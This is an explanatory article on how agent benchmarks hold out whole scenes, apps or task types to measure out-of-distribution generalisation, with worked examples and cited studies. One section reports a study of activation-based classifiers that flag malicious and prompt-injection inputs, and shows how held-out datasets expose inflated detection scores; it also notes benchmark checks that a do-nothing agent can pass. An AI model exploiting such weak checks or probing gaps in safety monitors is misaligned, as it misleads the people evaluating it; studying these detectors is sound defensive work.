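# Held-out scene splits for testing AI agents on out-of-distribution tasks: design choices and what they can show about generalisation

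## What is a held-out scene split, and why do agent benchmarks use one?

A held-out scene split divides a benchmark, a standard collection of test tasks, between training and testing. The designers sort the tasks into categories called scenes, for instance one scene per app, and keep some scenes out of training. A model's score on these held-out scenes gives some idea of how far its training carries over to new kinds of work. AI researchers use these splits mainly for agents, because people give agents jobs that nobody listed in advance.

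An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is a function or app interface that the agent can call, such as one that runs a search or makes a payment. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a backbone model and a harness. The backbone is the pretrained language model from which any further training starts, and the harness is the software around it that runs the tool calls and passes the results back to the model.

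### A small invented benchmark

Suppose a team builds a benchmark out of six everyday apps: email, calendar, music, shopping, notes and payments. Each app is a scene, and for each scene the team writes 50 items, which are test tasks with their own pass/fail check or score. One item in the payments scene might be "Pay Dana back for half of last night's dinner." The agent has to find the dinner in the transaction history, halve the amount, look up Dana's account and send the money. The check then compares the app's database with the expected state.

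The team holds out notes and payments. From each of the other four apps (email, calendar, music and shopping), it puts 40 items into the training set and saves 10 for the test set, so the agent trains on 160 items. The test set has 140 items. The 40 from the four training apps are in-distribution (ID), because the agent trained on other items from the same apps. The 100 from notes and payments are out-of-distribution (OOD), because no training items came from those scenes. The label OOD describes how the team built the split and doesn't prove that the items are new to the model, whose pretraining data may have included a great deal about payment apps.

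Training usually takes one of two forms. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from recorded examples of good behaviour, and in reinforcement fine-tuning it attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward for success. Say the agent passes 30 per cent of the ID items and 26 per cent of the OOD items before training, and 60 and 38 per cent afterwards. Its gain is 30 points on ID items and 12 points on OOD items. After training its ID-OOD gap, the ID score minus the OOD score, is 22 points. Had the team tested only on the four practised apps, it would have seen the 30-point gain and had no way of knowing how much of it depended on those apps. (Had it drawn its test items at random from all six, every app could have turned up in training.)

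*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) held out 40 tasks from the same family as its training tasks. The success rate on these tasks rose from 10.0 to 27.5 per cent after training. The paper treats that rise as an in-distribution check that the training pipeline works, and uses five outside benchmarks to test for transfer.

Papers use different names for the two sides of the split. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses "held-in" and "held-out" for environments that other papers would call ID and OOD. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses "seen" and "unseen" for tasks. It trains on 13 categories of automatically generated puzzles and withholds 10 other categories from training, such as calendar arithmetic and syllogisms.

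### Two meanings of "scene"

In robotics and navigation research, a scene is a physical place, such as a room, a building or a map. In tool use, it is a category of tasks that share a setting, such as an app, a domain or a task type. Below, "scene" alone refers to the tool-use kind, and "physical scene" refers to a place. Both fields use the same method of holding out whole places or categories, and navigation researchers used it before language-model agents existed.

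*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced Room-to-Room, a task in which an agent follows written directions ("go up the stairs and turn right") through photographic scans of real buildings. The dataset splits 90 buildings into 61 for training, 11 for validation and 18 for the final test. It also holds out 1,020 instructions from the training buildings, so that agents can be tested on new directions in both familiar and unfamiliar buildings. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal. The best trained agent succeeded in 38.6 per cent of attempts in familiar buildings and 21.8 per cent in new ones. An agent that walked in a random direction succeeded in 15.9 and 16.3 per cent respectively, which is some evidence that the new buildings were not simply harder to navigate. During training, performance levelled off early in the new buildings but kept improving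 in the training buildings.

That gap was specific to the agents of that time. The best agent in *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation by Generating Future-View Image Semantics* (2023) reached 72 per cent on the unseen test buildings, compared with 86.4 per cent for people following the same kind of directions in the original experiment.

ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores that agent researchers often use, tests on new scenes in the navigation sense but not in the tool-use sense. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, note that its held-out set has rooms the agent never saw in training, but that every held-out chore belongs to one of the same six task types as the training chores. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the official splits of ALFWorld and of ScienceWorld, a similar game of school science experiments, for keeping the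 test tasks too close to the training tasks. It regroups the tasks, trains on the easier groups and tests on the harder ones, so the held-out groups are harder as well as new.

### Held-out task clusters in language models

The category version of the method has a well-known precedent in instruction tuning, the fine-tuning of a language model on many tasks phrased as plain instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested whether this tuning improved their model, FLAN, on types of task it had not trained on. They grouped 62 text datasets into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, sentiment analysis or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

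Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included no dataset from any cluster to which it belonged. This was stricter than some earlier work, which required only that the dataset itself be missing from training. For each cluster they tested, Wei and colleagues trained a separate model on everything except that cluster. Paraphrase datasets seemed to them too similar to inference, so they also left out the paraphrase cluster when testing inference, and the inference cluster when testing paraphrase. Any split by category requires judgements of this kind, including a split by scene, where someone has to decide which scenes are different enough to count as separate.

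Under this definition of "unseen", the 137-billion-parameter tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither received worked examples. In another experiment, average performance on three held-out clusters rose as the team added more clusters to training. But instruction tuning worsened performance on the held-out clusters for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The definition applies unchanged to today's agents, but the size threshold may not, because the study tested 2021 models on single-turn text problems.

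### Why general agents need a harder holdout

Kapoor and colleagues make the most direct case for holding out whole kinds of task. They point out that agent benchmarks are small, typically a few hundred items, and that a developer can write knowledge of those items straight into the agent's program. In principle, a lookup table would score 100 per cent on many of these benchmarks. A lookup table would be obvious, but milder versions are hard to spot, and developers can build them without meaning to. In older machine learning, a model did one job, such as classifying images, so new images were a sufficient test. An agent that should handle whatever a user asks of a web browser has to be tested on kinds of task its developers had not seen.

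Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out set should differ from its training set. They distinguish four levels of generality. A distribution-specific benchmark covers one task under stable conditions, such as US grade-school maths problems. A task-specific benchmark also covers one task, such as booking a flight, but allows for changing conditions, because an agent that breaks when the airline redesigns its website is of little use. A domain-general benchmark covers any task within a domain, such as web browsing. A fully general benchmark covers multiple domains, such as browsing the web and controlling a robot, though they doubt that this level needs a separate benchmark.

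In 2024 they sorted 17 agent benchmarks into these levels and checked what each held out. The expanded version, *AI Agents That Matter*, appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in May 2025 and covers 33 benchmarks, including the original 17.

| Level of generality | What the benchmark should hold out | Appropriate holdout, 2024 count | Appropriate holdout, 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
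| Distribution-specific | In-distribution samples | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Out-of-distribution samples | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| Fully general | Domains | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

In the second column, a "sample" is an item, and a "task" is a kind of task, such as booking a flight, which makes it close to a scene. "Out-of-distribution samples" are items of a familiar kind under changed conditions, whereas in a scene split an OOD item is one whose whole category was missing from training. A domain-general benchmark therefore needs a held-out scene split, but such a split would suit a fully general benchmark only if the scenes were as broad as domains.

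Of the eight domain-general benchmarks in the first count, only Mind2Web had an appropriate holdout. It is a collection of tasks on real websites, and it holds out two top-level categories of site (Information and Service). Seven of the 17 benchmarks in that count had no holdout and no plan to add one. The marking was lenient, since a stated intention to create the right holdout counted as having it. In the larger survey, 17 of 33 had no holdout and no plan to add one, including 10 of the 16 newly added benchmarks. The second survey mostly widened the sample, so the two results don't show a trend over time, but they make it unlikely that the first sample was unusually poor by chance.

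The missing holdouts in the table are a matter of fact, but the level of generality is often a guess, as Kapoor and colleagues admit, because many designers never said how general an agent their benchmark was for. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that claims about agents are similarly imprecise. One agent is said to generalise because it can move objects about in various indoor settings, another because it can also do so outdoors, and another because it can handle travel, information and shopping websites. Zhang and colleagues define generalisability as consistently high performance across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those that differ from the agent's fine-tuning data. They give the example of an agent trained only on Delta's website that must book a ticket on Frontier's. This is an OOD test if each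 website is a scene, but an ID test with an unfamiliar page layout if ticket booking is the scene. They propose that researchers state the level explicitly, on an agreed scale from broad domains down to particular tasks.

### The STeP agent on WebArena

Kapoor and colleagues' main example of a shortcut comes from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of six websites, including Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. An agent called STeP led WebArena's public ranking with a score of 35.8 per cent, more than double that of the best baseline agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 points ahead of the next entry. STeP's developers had written fixed routines for the kinds of task in WebArena. For example, several Reddit tasks require the agent to visit a user's profile, and STeP's routine was to add "/user/" and the user's name to the end of the site's current address.

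This works as long as Reddit keeps that address format. A task can require dozens of such routines, so small risks compound. If each routine had a 2 per cent chance of failing (an invented figure), 24 in a row would all succeed only about 62 per cent of the time. The routines would not help on a website that STeP's developers had not prepared for. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP's accuracy to be drastically lower on new websites, but they did not test this, and WebArena has no held-out websites for such a test.

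STeP's developers set out to build reusable routines for tasks known beforehand, and the design is reasonable for that purpose. But a company could be misled if it treats the 35.8 per cent score as a forecast of how the agent would do on its own website. WebArena fails the survey's test as a domain-general benchmark because it lacks new kinds of task, and as a task-specific one because it lacks websites that change over time.

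The 35.8 per cent has other weaknesses that a held-out split would not fix. The STeP evaluation left out eight tasks, and its logs marked some failed tasks as solved. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate that WebArena's own answer checks inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent. They also found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Those tasks are deliberately impossible, and the check only tests whether the database is unchanged, a flaw that using new scenes would not fix.

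Kapoor and colleagues suggest a suitable holdout for most of the benchmarks in their survey. MobileAgentBench tests agents on ten Android apps, and they suggest keeping some of those apps out of training. FlowBench covers six domains of workflow planning, and they would hold out some of the domains. AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, already holds out some apps.

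## How does holding out whole scenes differ from holding out random tasks?

In the six-app benchmark, the team kept the notes and payments apps out of training. It could instead have picked 10 of each app's 50 items at random for the test and trained the agent on the other 40. This is called a random held-out split and is the usual practice in machine learning. The agent would then practise on all six apps, so its test score would measure how well it handles new items in familiar apps rather than how well it handles unfamiliar apps.

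### What each split estimates

Write p(s | A) for the chance that an agent passes a fresh item from scene s after training on the scenes in A. The score on a random split estimates

R = Σ wₛ · p(s | all scenes)

where the sum runs over all scenes and wₛ is the share of items that come from scene s (one sixth for each app here). The score on a scene split estimates

G = average of p(s | training scenes) over the held-out scenes s

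R averages six terms, one for each app, and the agent has trained on all six apps. G averages two terms, one for notes and one for payments, after the agent has trained on the other four apps.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, apply the same distinction to whole environments, such as a simulated web shop and a block-pushing puzzle. For "in-domain" testing they split the tasks within each environment into non-overlapping training and validation sets, and for "cross-domain" testing they split the environments themselves. They count an agent that trains on Amazon and shops on eBay as in-domain, and they say that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is also in-domain.

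R is the more useful estimate for an office that will only ever use these six apps, where G would probably underestimate the agent's performance. An office that expects to add an expenses app next year needs something like G.

But G describes only notes and payments. To use it as a forecast for the expenses app, the team has to assume that its two held-out apps resemble a sample of the apps it cares about. Zhang (2026) makes this point more generally in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and skills. Drawing on a guideline that requires every clinical trial to state the population its result describes, Zhang asks the same of agent evaluations. For a scene split, that population is made up of scenes, and the sample is often tiny.

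In an invented example, the agent's true success rate on unpractised apps varies from app to app with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the team draws two apps at random, the choice of apps alone gives the average success rate a standard error of about 11 points. The choice of 100 items within those apps adds about 5. Writing 500 items per app instead of 50 would cut the 5 to about 1.5 but leave the 11 unchanged. If the team instead picked notes and payments because they were easy to build, no standard error accounts for the difference between those two apps and the rest.

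In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, first on a larger model's successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it on new instances of the training tasks ("held-out goals") and on tasks left out of training ("held-out tasks"). They treat the first score as a measure of reliability and the second as a measure of transfer. On MiniWoB++, a set of short web tasks, the trained model scored 67.2 per cent on the new instances and 63.3 per cent on the new tasks. On WorkArena, a set of office tasks, it scored 35.4 and 28.8 per cent.

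The MiniWoB++ scores look close, but the model had started from 29.5 per cent on the practised tasks and 36.4 per cent on the new ones. So it gained 38 points on the first and 27 on the second. The two sets of tasks weren't equally hard to begin with, which is a problem for any comparison of R with G. (Vattikonda and colleagues also chose which version of the model to report by its score on the held-out goals, and this favours that score a little.)

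### Sibling items

Random splits have a further weakness because most benchmark designers create items from templates. They fill in each template's blanks in several ways, which produces a family of similar items. A random split then puts members of the same family on both sides.

Suppose each app in the invented benchmark has 10 templates with 5 items each. One template is "Pay {person} back for half of {occasion}", which includes the item about Dana's dinner. If the team draws 10 of the app's 50 items at random for the test, there is about a 1 in 1,700 chance that the other four items from a given test item's template are all in the test set too. Almost every test item therefore has at least one item from its template in training.

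In the original split of this benchmark, the trained agent passed 60 per cent of ID items and 38 per cent of OOD items. Nearly all of those ID items had siblings from the same template in training. Suppose the team retrains the agent, leaving some of the four apps' templates out of training, and it passes 45 per cent of items from those templates. Then 15 of the 22 points in the ID-OOD gap had to do with familiar templates, and only 7 with familiar apps. The 60 per cent is still the right forecast if users' requests come from the same ten templates per app. Real users' requests are unlikely to be that limited, so 45 per cent would be a closer forecast for them, even on apps the agent knows well.

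Items that don't share a template can still be siblings in looser ways. All the payments items might use one database, so an agent that saw Dana's account number in training could skip looking it up. All items in an app also share its functions, including their names, required date formats and error messages. Holding out templates removes only the siblings that share a template, while holding out the whole app also removes those that share a database or functions, provided that no other app uses the same database.

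Real agent benchmarks contain many closely related tasks. Annotators wrote 241 templates for *WebArena* (2023) and turned them into 812 tasks, an average of 3.3 per template. One template asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, with the site names left blank. Tasks from this template are not duplicates, because the steps can differ from site to site. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder benchmark built in the same way, has 117 templates with about 4.5 tasks each. *TimeWarp* (2026) avoids templates because they tend to produce redundant variations. Yet each of its 231 goals appears in six versions of the web environment, so a random split of the resulting 1,386 tasks would still put most goals on both sides of the split.

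Researchers who train on WebArena-style tasks have dealt with this differently. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) samples 88 of the 812 tasks for testing, keeping the mix of intents the same, and uses the other 724 to fill a memory of past attempts for agents to draw on. This split suits a study of whether agents can reuse experience on similar work. It also makes sibling tasks especially useful to the agent, because the record of one may contain most of the solution to another. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) splits VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with images, by template within each website, so the two sides of the split share no templates but can share every website.

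How much sibling tasks in training inflate a test score has to be measured, and in one case they seem not to have inflated the gain at all. In *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a module that rewrites cluttered web pages into a simpler form for an agent to read. Of their 165 WebArena test tasks, 117 belonged to task types that also occurred in training and 48 did not. The module raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate by 6 per cent on both groups. This makes sense because explaining what a page's buttons and menus do is much the same job whatever the task. But 6 per cent of 48 tasks is about three tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Both groups also came from the same websites, so the result doesn't show what would happen on a new one.

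### Leave-one-scene-out testing

A team with six apps doesn't have to stake everything on notes and payments. It can train six agents, each on five of the apps, and test each agent on the app it missed. The average score is then

L = average of p(s | all scenes except s) over all scenes s

Leave-one-scene-out testing holds out each scene in turn, so the team doesn't have to choose which scenes to exclude from training and can see how much scores vary between scenes. Each agent also trains on nearly the whole benchmark. The FLAN experiments used a similar method.

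Holding out each app in turn takes six training runs instead of one, which is a serious obstacle when each run involves reinforcement learning on a large model. L also measures six agents that nobody will deploy, since the final agent would normally train on all six apps. Six scores are a small sample, and they aren't fully independent, because any two of the agents share four of their five training apps. Liu and colleagues do roughly the reverse, training on one of their four environments at a time and testing on the other three. This needs only one training environment per run but requires the agent to generalise much further.

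### The leave-one-dataset-out study

The method takes little compute when the model under test is small. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied it to simple statistical classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt and label the prompt malicious or benign. These classifiers are not agents, but the comparison of evaluation methods is unusually clean because Fomin scored the same kind of classifier under each.

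Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. Some datasets contained attacks, and others contained ordinary material such as office emails and general questions. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation is a random held-out split repeated five times. It shuffles the prompts, divides them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on every dataset but one and tests on the one left out. Fomin merged a dataset of 114 prompts into a larger one with the same set-up, which left 17 datasets and therefore 17 rounds.

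The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Language model supplying the activations | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
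| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gaps range from about 0.08 to about 0.17 AUC. The four models were also hard to tell apart under cross-validation, because they all looked almost perfect. A conventional test set was no better, since the Llama classifier scored 0.997 on the official test portions of six datasets.

The gap probably arises because a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so for those, knowing the source is enough to label the prompt. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right up to 96.6 per cent of the time. Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap, because among five datasets that mixed malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points higher under cross-validation than with the dataset held out. Fomin also tried removing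 features that seemed tied to particular datasets, which barely changed the results, and does not claim to have shown that such shortcuts cause the gap.

Accuracy varied widely around the average. The Llama classifier's accuracy on a held-out dataset ranged from 42.8 per cent for a set of harmful requests to 99.6 per cent for a set of ordinary questions, so a study that held out only one dataset could have reported almost any figure in that range. Results for the same dataset also differed between models. The Llama classifier detected 98.9 per cent of the attacks in a set called InjecAgent, while the smallest Qwen classifier detected none. This variation is a good reason to rotate which dataset is held out when practical.

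Fomin then held out whole categories of prompt, such as all the harmful requests or all the benign sources. This leave-one-category-out test lowered the AUC by a further 2.8 points and accuracy by 2.6. Results for most categories hardly changed, but accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 per cent. That category consisted of two datasets with similar contents, so when Fomin held out only one, the other was still in the training data. Holding out one of two shopping apps in an agent benchmark and training on the other would create the same problem.

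The size of these gaps shouldn't be carried over to agents, which have no label to guess from a prompt's style and usually have to complete several steps. Leave-one-dataset-out also doesn't measure newness alone. Fomin notes that it understates the gap in real use if the datasets were built using the same methods, and that it can err in either direction if they don't represent real traffic. G depends on the same sampling assumption.

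### ALFWorld's "unseen" split

Some kinds of holdout fall between new items and new scenes, and their names can mislead. The most familiar case is *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text game of household chores built from 120 rooms and six task types, such as cleaning or heating an object and then putting it somewhere. It has 3,553 training tasks and two official test sets. The 140 "seen" tasks repeat combinations of task type, object, destination and room from training, but with the objects in different places. The 134 "unseen" tasks take place in rooms that don't appear in training, with different furniture and layouts.

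Shridhar and colleagues describe the seen set as a test of in-distribution generalisation and the unseen set as a test of out-of-distribution generalisation. Later papers have kept this description, including *Learning How to Remember* (2026), which presents the unseen set as a test of "zero-shot transfer in out-of-distribution environments". The unseen set is out-of-distribution by room, but every item in it is in-distribution by task type, because the six types are the same as in training.

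A new room changes rather little for an agent that works in text. The game opens by listing the furniture and appliances the agent can go to, and the commands are the same everywhere. To heat an apple, the agent still has to find it, take it to the microwave, heat it and carry it to its destination, though in an unfamiliar kitchen it may have to open different cupboards first. The original results are consistent with this. Shridhar and colleagues' text agent, trained on all six task types, completed 40 per cent of tasks in seen rooms and 35 per cent in unseen ones. For three of the six types, agents trained on that type alone did better in unseen rooms than in seen ones. New rooms were much harder in the image-based version of the same chores, where the agent had to recognise objects and move around, and success fell from 19 to 10 per cent.

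Current models can complete nearly all the tasks in the text version. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* reports that Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 29.9 per cent on the unseen set without training and 94.1 per cent after plain supervised fine-tuning. The game's rule-based expert, a hand-written program of the kind that supplied the training examples, scored 89.6 per cent. The fine-tuned model could outscore the expert partly because it was fine-tuned only on the expert's successful attempts.

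A score of 94.1 per cent is good evidence that the model learned six household procedures and can carry them out in a house it has not seen before, but it is no evidence about a seventh procedure. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* finds that scores drop steeply when training omits some of the task types. The high score also makes it hard to tell whether another training method is better, because the model failed only about eight of the 134 tasks.

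## What do designers hold back, and how do they draw the split?

ALFWorld's official split holds back rooms. Designers of benchmarks for tool-using agents more often hold back a function, an app, a subject or a kind of job. They must then label the items, select the scenes to hold out, decide where to put items that span both sides of the split, keep duplicates on the same side, set up validation and check for leaks. Papers tend to describe these steps only in an appendix, although a small change in any of them can alter what the out-of-distribution score measures.

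### Units that can be held back

The mildest holdout is a new combination of familiar parts. In the six-app benchmark, an agent might practise email items and calendar items separately and then face an item that needs both apps. *DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) includes a large test of this sort. It runs real Linux applications and arranges their windows in different ways to produce training data for models that find the right place to click on a crowded screen. An item here is a single click. The dataset has about 324,000 desktop arrangements, which the paper calls "scenes", made from 19 applications, seven visual themes and seven screen resolutions. One of its four test sets consists of new arrangements whose applications, themes and resolutions all occur in training. The other three hold back three applications, one theme and one resolution respectively.

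A split can change the subject matter of the tasks while keeping the software the same. *Skill0.5* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that matches a request and buys it, by product category. The agent trains on requests for clothing, electronics, footwear and a mixed "Other" category. The held-out categories are accessories, beauty and health, and home decor. The shop works the same way in every category, so only the products and the words that describe them change.

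*When History Lies* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) holds out individual functions. Its benchmark tests whether misleading entries in a conversation's history, such as a failed call with a wrong argument name, cause an agent to get its next step wrong. The conversations are about airline bookings and retail orders. Six functions never appear as the correct next call in training, including one that updates the passengers on a reservation and one that changes the address on a pending order. Related functions from the same families stay in training, so the agent has similar examples to copy from.

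Holding out an app removes all its functions. AppWorld has 463 ordinary functions in nine apps, and its official split treats Amazon and Gmail as unseen. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this split in *ToolCompass* to test a method that trains a model to represent functions with the same job in similar ways, whichever app they belong to. They hope that practice at searching for songs on Spotify, for example, will help the agent search for products on Amazon. The agent can read the descriptions of Amazon's and Gmail's functions only during the test.

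Fang and colleagues also split FTRL, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by calling tools. They hold out five of its 27 subject domains: health, the performing arts, politics and law, sport, and zoology. Training also excludes the tools for those subjects, so this is a bigger change than the one in WebShop. The agent still trains on tools with the same functions, such as looking up a fact or comparing options, in the other 22 subjects. A separate experiment holds out three kinds of function (calculating, analysing and classifying) instead of subjects.

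A task-type holdout can keep the surroundings the same and change the task. Zhu and colleagues split ALFWorld's six household chores this way. Their agent trains on putting an object somewhere, either as it is, after cooling it, or after cleaning it. It is then tested on heating an object, examining one under a lamp, and moving two objects. Moving two objects is closer to the training chores because it repeats one of them, whereas the lamp chore ends in an action the agent never practised.

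A new task that closely resembles the training tasks can also mislead an agent. In one transcript, an agent trained with a rival method had to put a hot potato in the fridge. It heated the potato, carried it to the fridge and then cooled it, as it had learned to do with fridges in training. The agents in this study also receive short written tips for the new chore at test time, so the split partly tests whether they can follow unfamiliar instructions.

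The largest change is to replace the whole environment, as Liu and colleagues did. Fang and colleagues did the same when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on FTRL and tested it on AppWorld. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that rewards or penalises whole attempts. The model passed 53.0 per cent of the AppWorld tasks, compared with 57.2 per cent for the same model trained on AppWorld itself. Without the untrained model's score, we can't tell how much training on FTRL contributed.

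This ordering follows how much the designer changes, but a small change may be harder for a model than a large one. Before any training on DeskForge, the open model InternVL3.5-8B clicked in the right place 61.5 per cent of the time in the test set with held-out applications, but only 47.6 per cent of the time at the held-out resolution (2880 × 1800). That resolution is well within the range that DeskForge covers.

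The splits also differ greatly in size, which affects any average taken across them.

| Study and benchmark | Held out | Training items | ID test items | OOD test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, misleading histories | Six functions | 9,901 | 2,375 | 600 |
| Fang and colleagues, AppWorld | Two apps | 90 | 168 | 417 |
| Fang and colleagues, FTRL | Five subject domains | 1,615 | 168 | 32 |
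| Zhu and colleagues, WebShop | Three product categories | 3,320 | 454 | 207 |

### Labelling the scenes

Some benchmarks come with usable labels. Every ordinary AppWorld function belongs to an app, so the functions a task needs determine which apps it uses. WebShop's 12,087 requests had no such labels. Zhu and colleagues sorted them by keyword into seven categories, and more than 60 per cent ended up in "Other".

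A catch-all category is risky on the training side of a split. If a request for a beauty product contains none of the beauty keywords, it is labelled "Other" and the agent can train on it. Zhu and colleagues describe the held-out categories' vocabulary and matching rules as entirely absent from training, which is hard to guarantee with a catch-all of this size. They cut "Other" from about 6,600 training requests to 1,000 by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the request least similar to those already chosen. This keeps the sample varied but also tends to pick unusual requests, which may well include mislabelled ones. Leaving "Other" out of both sides would have been safer, but it would have removed nearly a third of the training items.

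For FTRL, Fang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-sol, label 4,545 tools by subject and by function. Three people then checked the function labels of 200 of them. Their labels had a kappa of 0.83, a measure of agreement that discounts chance matches and has a maximum of 1. That is good agreement, but the main FTRL split depends on the subject labels, which this figure doesn't cover. Under the labelling instructions, a tool that involves several subjects is also labelled with only the dominant one. A tool that is partly about law can therefore stay in training while "politics and law" is held out.

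Labels can also come from what tasks share. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Beyond Linear Decodability* for simulated robots that pick up and move objects. They put two tasks in the same physical scene if the tasks share either a set of objects and placement areas or a file of starting positions. These links chain together, so if task A shares its objects with B, and B shares its starting positions with C, all three belong to one physical scene. Without this rule, A could go into training and C into the test set, even though both overlap with B.

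Chaining works less well when the items overlap heavily. Suppose the six-app team linked any two apps that occur together in an item. A few items that combine email with calendar, calendar with notes, and so on would join all six apps into one scene, leaving the team nothing to hold out.

### Choosing which scenes to hold out

A designer who chooses the held-out scenes by hand can make sure that they differ from the training scenes and from each other, but can also, knowingly or not, pick scenes that suit a favoured method. Publishing the choice before the first training run removes most of that worry.

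Choosing at random avoids the problem, but when there are few scenes it can leave a whole kind of task out of training. One of the 15 ways to pick two of the six apps holds out shopping and payments, the only two in which the agent spends money. An agent trained on the other four would never practise spending money, so its OOD score would reflect a new kind of task as well as new apps.

A quota lets chance decide while keeping every kind of job in training. Ji and colleagues use one for their robots. They first sort tasks into kinds, such as "put a different object in the basket". Write G_k for the set of physical scenes that contain tasks of kind k, and |G_k| for the number of scenes in it. The starting quota is

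m_k = max(1, round(|G_k| / 3))

This holds out about a third of the scenes for each kind, and at least one. With 10 scenes it gives 3, and with 11 it gives 4. But for a kind that occurs in only one scene it gives 1, which would remove that kind from training altogether. Ji and colleagues therefore use an adjusted quota q_k:

q_k = 0 if |G_k| = 1, and otherwise q_k = min(|G_k| − 1, m_k)

The zero protects the rare kinds. The second part never changes the result in practice, because m_k is already at most |G_k| − 1 whenever a kind has two or more scenes.

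The program then goes through the scenes once, in random order. It holds out a scene only if every kind of task in that scene has some quota left, and then reduces each of those quotas by one. Here is how the rule could work for the six apps.

| Kind of job | Apps that contain it | m_k | q_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a list | All six | 2 | 2 |
| Send something to a person | Email, calendar, payments | 1 | 1 |
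| Spend money | Shopping, payments | 1 | 1 |
| Play audio | Music | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the random order begins with payments, shopping and notes. Payments involves searching, sending and spending, all of which have quota left, so the program holds it out. That uses up the quotas for sending and spending and leaves a quota of one for searching. Shopping stays in training because no spending quota remains. Notes involves only searching, so the program holds it out too. The searching quota is now zero, and the other three apps stay in training. The payments app will be new to the agent, but in training the agent will have spent money in the shopping app and sent things by email.

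No random order could hold out music in this example, because no other scene involves playing audio. The rule always keeps such unusual scenes in training, so the OOD score doesn't measure how an agent would handle that sort of scene. The rule held out 7 of 24 physical scenes in Ji and colleagues' first benchmark and 6 of 18 in their second. Only 2 of the 7 kinds of task in the first benchmark, and 5 of the 11 in the second, had any held-out scene. Ji and colleagues therefore describe their test as one of familiar kinds of task in unfamiliar scenes, and they make no claim about kinds missing from training.

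This holdout is also narrower than a full held-out scene split because it applies only to the extra training that teaches the robot which object or place an instruction refers to. The movement demonstrations stay the same, so the robot may already have practised movements in the "held-out" scenes.

Whether a quota is a good idea depends on the research question. Fang and colleagues' subject split of FTRL follows the same principle, since every kind of function in the held-out subjects also occurs in training. Their function split breaks that principle to test what happens when the kind of function is new.

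### Items that touch both sides

Many useful tasks involve several apps, and some of those apps may be held out while others are not. AppWorld has a simple rule for this. A test task that needs at least one function from Amazon or Gmail is OOD, however many other apps it uses, and a test task that needs neither is ID. In symbols, if A(x) is the set of apps that item x needs and U is the set of held-out apps, then

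x is OOD if A(x) ∩ U contains at least one app, and ID if it contains none.

No training task needs either app, but OOD tasks can also involve familiar apps. One of the tasks that Fang and colleagues describe asks the agent to open a draft in Gmail, replace a wrongly attached CV with a photo from the user's files, and send the email. Gmail is new to the agent, but the file system is not. All three agents in their transcripts made several calls searching folders for the photo. An agent that ran out of steps during this search would fail an OOD task because of a familiar app.

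A stricter rule could reserve the OOD label for items in which every app is new. The team would then have to discard the mixed items or move them to another split, and moving them into training would give the agent practice with Gmail. Keeping AppWorld's rule and reporting the mixed items separately would be better. A low score on the items that use only new apps would then be clearer evidence that the agent struggles with those apps.

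The "at least one" rule can also exclude many tasks from training. Suppose a benchmark has nine apps and holds out two, and each task uses three different apps drawn uniformly at random. The chance that a task avoids both held-out apps is (7 × 6 × 5) / (9 × 8 × 7), or about 42 per cent, so about 58 per cent of tasks could not be used for training. If each task used only one app, about 22 per cent would be excluded.

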